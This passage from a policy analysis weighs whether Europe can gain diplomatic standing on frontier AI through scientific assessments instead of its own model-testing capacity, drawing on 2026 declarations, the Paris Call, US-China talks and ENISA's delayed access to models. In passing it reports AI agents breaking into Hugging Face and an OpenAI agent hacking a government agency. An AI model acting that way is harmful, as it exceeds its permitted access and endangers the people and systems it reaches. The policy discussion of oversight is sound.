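- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

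These requests suggest that the signatories do not consider published assessments sufficient. If they could learn what they needed to know about new models from existing reports, they would have little reason to demand access for evaluators. The assessments may also have encouraged the demand, since the safety report describes at length how little outsiders can check. The text does not show how much either consideration mattered.

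The leaders asked for access to "trusted evaluation", not for a laboratory in every country. This could mean that a few institutes test models and share the results, which would suit most of the signatories. Asking for tests is also easy when others would have to pay for them, and the text commits no government to any spending.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. The next day, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

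On 23 September, France, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting of the Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both accepted there that no state or company could manage the risks alone, according to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. Bengio also spoke.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

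Two days later, the United States and China, neither of which had joined the Finnish and Norwegian call, announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. It does not include the EU or any European government.

European expertise can influence such talks only indirectly. Both countries have nationals on the UN scientific panel, and officials of both can read the safety report. Either side could use a finding that Europeans had helped to write, but Europeans would have no say in how it was used or what the two governments agreed. Europe's absence is weak evidence about the quality of its science, since Britain, which has a testing institute, is also absent.

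### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November. According to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, the leaders of eight other countries took part: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD also joined. Altman and Amodei represented their companies, and Bengio was among the researchers.

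The French presidency's list included no official EU representative, which led dpa-AFX to ask whether France was bypassing the EU. The absence is striking because the Commission's new powers under the AI Act give it the strongest means of any European authority to obtain the access the meeting was about.

Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Three are in the EU, and Norway is also in Europe. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, but Japan is not on the list that the Canadian prime minister's office published. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives that list in full.

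Ten companies signed too: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The remaining signatories were four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero and the French non-profit SaferAI.

The table compares the three declarations, using the September call's list at its launch and the Paris Call's list on 10 November.

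| | Paris summit, February 2025 | Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 61 | 20 | 6 |
| China | yes | no | no |
| France | yes | no | yes |
| Germany | yes | yes | no |
| United Kingdom | no | no | no |
| United States | no | no | no |

Fewer countries joined as the texts became more specific about frontier AI, but the meetings also differed in size, and both of the later texts remained open for more countries to join. Fifteen of the 20 countries that joined the September call were missing from the Paris Call. For most of them, the simplest explanation is that their leaders did not attend the meeting.

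The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation: the Hiroshima process, the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, the G7 meeting in Évian, the Security Council meeting of September, and the Finnish and Norwegian call. All of these are diplomatic processes or corporate promises. The list includes neither of the scientific assessments that Bengio chairs, although he took part in the meeting.

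The Hiroshima process regained the place it had lost in Évian. Finland and Norway benefited similarly, since other governments were citing their text within two months. Convening other governments had brought both France and Finland gains that outsiders can observe.

The signatories declared "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of their promises. Governments, developers and researchers would establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

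Such a repository could fill some of the gaps in the Hiroshima reports, and it would most help governments without testers. But limiting it to "non-sensitive" results would exclude those that matter most for weapons and cyberattacks. If developers decide what is sensitive, the repository may contain little that they would not have published anyway.

Developers also promised to describe the known risks of their systems, help independent experts evaluate them and create mechanisms for shutting them down. Governments agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

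The new framework would build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom became its coordinator when the name changed, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

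Britain is therefore helping to carry out a declaration it did not sign. This is good evidence that testing expertise can make a government useful to others, regardless of what they have agreed. The network also lets the EU rejoin work whose launch it apparently did not attend.

### Does the Paris Call have any force?

The French AI safety centre CeSIA said that the Paris Call is too weak to be effective. Stanciuc adds that the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. Companies could therefore publish results in the same format and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

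Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that a statement "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

Macron presented the result more confidently, saying "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities" (translated by NDTV, 2026). That overstates the agreement, since Britain, Japan and the United States took part without signing. His office also claimed that AI companies' commitments to a coordinated international response had come together for the first time. This is true only if a coordinated international response is defined narrowly, because the Paris Call itself cites the promises that companies made in Seoul.

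The best defence of the text is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, signed it. The September call was for mandatory testing, but no company had endorsed it. In November these two promised to let independent experts evaluate their models, though only voluntarily. Whether it was worth settling for voluntary evaluation to get their signatures depends on how much access the experts get, which the first entries in the repository should help to show.

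BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions whether the commitments can achieve much without the two countries that lead the global competition. Even if all ten companies complied fully, the commitments would not cover Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Which expertise governments advertised

Britain repeatedly cited its testing body, the AI Security Institute. At the UN on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered his country as an "honest broker" and praised the institute, which he said worked side by side with the United States and the leading laboratories (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). At Macron's meeting in November, he stressed "the expertise the UK could offer via the AI Security Institute" (UK Government's *PM call with President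 Macron of France* (2026)).

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan made a similar appeal after the same meeting. She referred to the expertise of the Japanese AI safety institute and called for more exchange between countries on assessing risks, according to Libnanews. She also said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Both governments that advertised their institutes offered technical help but did not sign the text.

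In October, Britain renewed a partnership with Canada in which Canada contributes its strength in AI research and Britain its "expertise in AI testing and evaluation", according to the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two governments plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore exchanging staff and coordinating some tests.

They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. No EU country belongs to it. British testing and this older alliance both give Britain access to the same conversations, so their effects are difficult to separate.

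When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading on AI safety, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to a $150 million investment in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. The money is for research, so Solomon was not claiming credit for the *International AI Safety Report*. But much of Bengio's public authority comes from chairing the report, and the Canadian government benefits from the association.

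The EU and its members seem to have drawn much less attention to their part in the assessments. Viola's speech in Geneva came closest to what Burnham and Takaichi did, but he spoke about the need for science in general. Spain and Estonia supported the UN's work on AI, but their contributions were diplomatic. No EU leader appears to have told Macron's meeting that researchers in France and Germany had led much of the drafting of the main report on the subject.

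One possible explanation for this difference is that a prime minister can offer other countries the services of an institute he controls, whereas France cannot do the same with an independent report. Another is that claiming national credit for the report would make it look less independent. The EU may therefore benefit from assessments that its leaders have good reason not to mention. That benefit would be hard to detect, both for outsiders and for a government deciding whether to fund such work.

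### Other reasons for getting invited

Finland and Norway achieved more in September than one would expect from their technical resources. Neither country has a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel or its own membership in the evaluation network. Yet they wrote a text that 18 other countries signed and that the Paris Call cites. The two leaders probably succeeded because of their contacts, timing and choice of a subject on which many governments already agreed.

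Bahrain and Sierra Leone also took part in Macron's meeting without belonging to the evaluation network. A host may invite a country for regional balance or because the two have good relations, so a list of participants is weak evidence that any one of them was invited for its expertise.

France has several advantages unrelated to scientific assessments. It chaired the G7, has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and is home to Mistral. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney named it as one of four countries at the forefront of AI, along with Canada, China and the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He was standing next to Macron at the time, which may have influenced what he said. If other leaders share his view, they have reason to accept a French invitation regardless of who wrote the safety report.

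The EU relied on its market and its laws. Nick Moës, who heads the policy organisation The Future Society, argued in September that rules in the EU and California push international companies to adapt their models everywhere. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company would rather follow the strictest rule than build a separate version for each jurisdiction. Developers therefore have a reason to talk to European officials, even those who have never tested a model.

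Industry matters to Washington as well. In June 2026 the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. The US had voted against the UN scientific panel in February. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the Trump administration values what Europeans can contribute to production more than their support for consensus science.

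### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, and will host its leaders in Manchester in November 2027. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted them to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four aims: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts and benefits for the public.

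Burnham's main evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he had asked it to publish. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

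The letter is a kind of assessment, because it includes judgments about where the technology is heading as well as test results. Burnham could present it as the view of people who examine unreleased models. In January 2025 the British government promoted the *International AI Safety Report* before a summit, and in November 2026 its prime minister relied on his own testers. Two occasions are too few to establish a trend, and the institute could answer within days of his conversations with it, whereas the report appears about once a year.

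Burnham also offered to open the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and it plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government's budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

This gives Britain something to bring to the negotiations but can't make the others agree. According to Politico's reporting, retold in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, the compact will need the approval of China, the United States and the technology industry. One person familiar with the British discussions spoke of building something like a coalition of the willing. Burnham will probably begin with private talks and avoid any major move when he takes over from Trump in Miami in December.

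## The argument that consensus science can replace testing capacity

A European government that wants a say on frontier AI could leave testing to others and put its money into the reports. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Scientific assessments affect what governments accept as fact about frontier AI.
2. Europeans shape the content of these assessments.
3. Other governments credit Europe for that work.
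4. The credit counts where the United States and China make the decisions.

If all four are true, Europe can gain diplomatic standing from its researchers without building expensive test facilities. The idea is attractive because test results go out of date when a developer releases its next model, and companies can refuse to let outsiders test their models. A good report can also persuade governments that would not trust a rival's laboratory.

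Even so, the premises would show only that assessment work adds to a government's standing. It could replace testing only if testing added little to the standing of a government that already helps write the reports.

"Europe" here mainly means the EU-27, because the United Kingdom already has testers. Supporters of one premise do not necessarily accept the others.

### Do assessments affect what governments accept as fact?

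UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" when the UN panel released its preliminary report. According to Xinhua, he stressed that the panel's science was available to every government. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), quotes a similar claim by Pouget and colleagues that "shared scientific understanding" was a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity.

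A precondition does not guarantee action, since governments can share an understanding and still do nothing. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available, but objects that it only gathers evidence and identifies where experts already agree. It has no procedure for bringing them to agreement, so a government that dislikes a finding can treat it as the writers' opinion.

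The UN panel, which was created after Bommasani wrote, partly answers this objection because its members report only findings with broad scientific support. However, he also warned that parallel attempts to build consensus can fragment it, and the two reports already define loss of control differently.

American behaviour is hard to interpret. Around the time the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump called fears that AI could endanger people a hoax, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Days later, his government agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials evidently accept that such incidents matter, but they could have learned this from the incidents themselves rather than from the panel.

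The premise is plausible for the many governments that have no evidence of their own. It also fits what officials and experts said privately in July, that different forums were converging on the same risks. It remains unproven for the United States.

### Do Europeans shape the content?

The research network ELLIS takes this view when it presents four members of the UN panel as a channel for European expertise. People at EU institutions hold three of the five leading posts on the safety report, but only 15% of all writing positions.

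Contributing to a report does not mean controlling it. Bengio has the final say on the safety report, government nominees can only comment, and there is no public evidence that any European government has changed a finding. The writers also depend on other people's tests, which are mostly American, and they cannot include results that a company keeps to itself.

Defenders of the premise can reply that control is too high a standard. A report's writers decide which studies to compare, how to define terms and how confident to sound. For example, whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as a loss of control depends on how that term is defined, and whoever drafts the definition can influence how governments react without overruling anybody.

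This reply works better for researchers than for their governments. Bengio appoints the writers and could choose different ones next time. A French ministry cannot rely on a researcher at a French institute to raise its concerns, and trying to do so would damage the report. Although the premise is true of European scientists, there is little evidence that it is true of European states.

### Do other governments credit Europe?

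Officials seem to act on this premise more than they argue for it. The British government promoted the first safety report before the Paris summit, and Canada's AI minister mentioned funding for Bengio when reporters asked whether his country was leading on AI safety. Both probably expected the association to reflect well on their countries, but neither explained why foreign governments would give them credit.

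But a report is persuasive partly because no government can claim it as its own. Bommasani writes that scientific consensus is credible when it comes from a legitimate process, reflects the evidence and is free from outside coercion. If Ursula von der Leyen told a Chinese delegation that the safety report was a European achievement, she would give them a reason to doubt it.

Many readers never learn where the report's authors work. The Standard's article on the report's presentation in Kenya repeatedly attributes findings just to "the report". A Kenyan official who read the article might well remember the finding that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa use AI, but would have no reason to credit Germany or France for it.

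A government could instead claim credit for organising a report. It can pay for a secretariat, guarantee the writers' independence and persuade other countries to take part, without claiming the findings as its own. Britain has done roughly this. But that credit goes to the organisers, who for the safety report are in London and Montreal. The EU-27 supplies writers but does not run the report. Hosting the secretariat might help, although Austria gained little identifiable benefit from hosting the institute behind the acid-rain model.

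A government may also benefit without credit, for example if its way of describing a problem becomes the usual one. That could change the outcome of a negotiation, but it would not get the government invited. This argument is more modest and probably better. For the EU-27, there is hardly any evidence for the premise itself.

### Does the credit count in Washington and Beijing?

*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, states that meaningful cooperation on AI will depend on agreements between those two countries. If so, a good reputation in Nairobi or Madrid matters only as far as it helps in Washington and Beijing. Pouget and colleagues argue that shared science helps negotiations in general, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the American or Chinese government would listen to Europeans because they had helped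 to write that science.

States with their own test results may not need the report. Before the leaders' meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a conversation between testers when he said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

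However, the American and Chinese governments have less testing capacity than one might expect. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Yet the US government's testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has broad powers over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

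Both governments might therefore benefit from outside advice, but they would not necessarily look for it in a report, or credit Europe if they did. They could ask companies in their own countries, and the US government already gets early access to some models under a voluntary scheme. The figures from Lee and Hedlin also suggest that these governments' biggest shortage is of people to run tests.

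Nothing in the diplomacy of 2026 suggests that Washington or Beijing listened to Europeans because of their work on the assessments. The idea that this work brings influence is mostly a hope for now, though it could become true if, for instance, the two governments needed wording that neither had written.

### When a developer and a report disagree

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a beginner attack a power grid, but an international report, citing outside researchers, concludes that it can. A minister in Madrid then has to tell parliament who is right.

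People who know the research could help her a good deal by checking whether the outsiders had tested the same version of the model, whether the developer had given it suitable tools, and whether the report had copied the figures correctly. The safety report's summary box on a hacking contest probably contains a mistake that anyone can find by following the references. If the disagreement is about methods, careful reading may settle it.

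If a question is about a particular model, somebody has to run that model. The EU had difficulty getting access to one in 2026. Anthropic presented Mythos in April and limited access to about 40 vetted organisations, none of them an EU body, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing because of the short notice, as Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports.

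ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. The two sides had argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the White House had restricted foreign access for part of that time. By then a newer version existed, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If the minister's question were about Mythos 5.1, ENISA could tell her only about Mythos 5.

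Even a test of the right version might not give her an answer. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. His first point holds only if the testers drew out everything the model could do. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

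Experts also do not agree on how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on combining quantitative risk models with independent evaluation, and on institutions that can keep those models up to date. This would require both testers and people who can synthesise their results.

If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, the minister may only have to decide whether the developer has made its case, not who is right. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want companies to provide positive evidence that their models are safe. The minister would still need experts to judge that evidence, and her power to demand it would have to come from the law because a report cannot grant it.

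### When governments need an answer within days

After a serious incident, ministers want to know quickly what happened and whether it could happen again. The assessments are far too slow for this. The UN panel published its brief on the July break-in more than nine weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it. Bommasani notes that a full edition of the safety report takes a team of over a hundred people many months.

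A testing institute might not have been quick enough either. OpenAI and METR had the company's records and still took almost six weeks after the disclosure to publish their investigations. An institute that had already tested the model could have told ministers within days whether the model was capable of such an attack, but it would have needed OpenAI's logs to say what the agents had done.

Governments may not know that an incident has happened. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, which the Center for AI Safety calls the first known case of its kind. A duty to report incidents promptly might have revealed the hack sooner, but a better assessment report or a better laboratory in Europe would not necessarily have done so.

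Experts can be more useful before an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the agreement on the planned channel between Washington and Beijing defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. Governments could use or adapt the OECD's existing definition, and officials could agree in advance on which facts to report.

A shared definition would still leave a harder problem, which the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes in the same article. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately. The accused government would probably have to show its rival some of the agents' records, and both would need somebody they trusted to read them.

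### When Washington and Beijing want a referee

The argument is strongest when two governments distrust each other's test results and so ask a third party to interpret both sets.

Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions, because these tests require deep access to the model and security clearance. Governments would then have to recognise one another's results, and someone would have to judge whether an American test was as demanding as a Chinese one. Researchers who have spent years comparing studies with different methods would be well qualified to make that judgement.

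They would want to see the instructions the testers gave the model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the failures. From these they might notice that one side had stopped testing too early. But if Beijing suspected an American company of handing over a weakened version of its model, the test records would not show whether it had. The Swedish seismologists who worked on the nuclear test ban could check both superpowers' claims against their own instruments. Europeans without testers would have to trust the side under suspicion or use somebody else's laboratory.

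They would also have to be acceptable to both governments. China may not consider America's allies neutral, while the United States treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to Clubic. The UN panel, which has two members from each country, might be a better candidate.

So far neither government seems to have asked for a referee. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not conclude an agreement to test each other's models for risks, although they came close in 2026, according to a report in The Information that the Center for AI Safety summarises.

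Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on trust in AI agents at the UN's telecommunications agency, does see a role for Europeans. She said Chinese and American firms could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards for agents, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. She was talking about making products work together securely, which is much less sensitive than judging a rival's tests.

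### The case for testing and access first

Many European leaders and experts would start with the models themselves. On 30 November 2026, von der Leyen said that access to the most advanced models was "also a question of geopolitical power", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, others would decide what it got.

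*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It concentrates on access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* that the economist Philippe Aghion and the former European commissioner Margrethe Vestager are among the people behind the strategy, which aims for 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. That target is very ambitious, since the United States and China together have most of that capacity.

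Von der Leyen and these experts are mainly interested in using the models, but testing them also requires access. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give testers a more central role. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments with capable institutes would then take part directly in decisions on which report writers could only advise. A government that expects such a treaty therefore has reason to build an institute now.

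The weakness of this position is that testers can lose their access. The British institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard. ECO reports that a British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials were worried this might be a sign of things to come. Having the best-funded institute in Europe and a good relationship with the developers did not secure Britain access to Mythos 5.1.

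### The case for doing both

Testing and assessment may complement each other, since a small testing body might become more influential if its staff also worked on the assessments. Araujo and colleagues found that testing was central to the work of the first AI safety institutes, and that the institutes used their technical focus and government backing to promote international coordination and scientific consensus.

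ENISA and the French institute INESIA will probably never test as many models as the British institute does, but the researchers who write the reports could tell them which tests nobody has done yet. If a small team ran one of those tests and the next report cited its results, governments that had never heard of the team would read them. The testers could also warn the writers when a company's figures looked wrong.

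This should appeal to the EU-27, which already has researchers in leading positions on the safety report. A modest testing team would already have a way to get its results into the report, unlike a team in a country starting from nothing. But a team that gets models five months late will have little new to contribute. And if European writers seemed to favour their own governments' institutes, they would damage the independence that makes the report useful.

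### The case for market size and law

Another explanation for Europe's standing is its market and legal powers, which have little to do with science. Companies deal with EU officials because they want to sell in the EU, and the AI Act gives those officials legal powers that no other European authority has.

ENISA's experience offers some support for this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for such models. About a week after the launch, ENISA had access to both Astra and Mythos 5. Clubic presents this access as one of the first practical applications of the Act.

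The timing is less conclusive than it appears. Anthropic had agreed in principle by June, before the powers took effect, and the White House later eased its restrictions on foreign access. The Commission has not said whether political pressure made the difference. Anthropic may have agreed because it knew the powers were coming, in which case the law worked without anyone using it. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary goodwill.

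In September, neither Britain's expertise nor the EU's law was enough to get access to Mythos 5.1. Strict rules may also affect the EU's standing with companies and governments differently, making an American developer answer the Commission's letters but the American government less willing to listen. The Commission has already agreed to relax parts of the AI Act to help European companies compete.

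It is easier to see how the Commission's legal powers give it influence than how scientific assessments would. A company that ignores the Commission can lose money, whereas a government that ignores a report on AI risk may suffer no consequences for years. But the Commission needs experts to tell it what to ask for, so scientific work could make its legal powers more effective.

### Why the British case cannot settle the question

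The United Kingdom tests models through an institute and runs most of the safety report's secretariat. Other governments invite it and accept its help, so supporters of assessment and supporters of testing can both cite it as a success.

The testing and the report began at almost the same time. In April 2023, the British government announced a task force on advanced AI, which later became the institute. At Bletchley Park that November, other governments agreed to support the report. The seven months between were too short to show what testing would have achieved alone, especially as the task force was still hiring. The institute has been involved in both activities ever since. Even foreign officials who talk to the British government may not know whether the testing or the report makes it worthwhile.

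Suppose Britain's chance of getting a clause into an international agreement had risen from 10% before 2023 to 50% today. Testing alone might have raised it to 50%, with the report adding nothing. Testing and the report might instead each have been enough to raise it to 30%, or each enough to raise it to 20%, with the rest coming from the combination. All three explanations fit the same two figures. Choosing between them would require knowing Britain's chance with only testing or only the report, and Britain has hardly ever had one without the other.

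Britain also has advantages that predate both. It has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Google DeepMind is based in London. These advantages might account for some of the 40 percentage points in the example.

Comparing countries does little to show whether assessment can replace testing. The EU-27 comes closest to having assessment without much testing, but its market and laws also affect how others treat it. The United States has a testing body and no nominee on the safety report's panel, but its influence is hard to attribute to an agency with a budget of $15 million. Japan has a safety institute, but it also launched the Hiroshima process, so its influence may not come from testing.

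The British case may become more informative. If developers continue to withhold their newest models from the British institute, the United Kingdom will still have the secretariat but less new evidence of its own. If other governments then lose interest in its views, access to models was probably important. If the secretariat instead moves to a permanent international home, as the British government has said it wants, Britain would keep its testers but lose its central role in the report.
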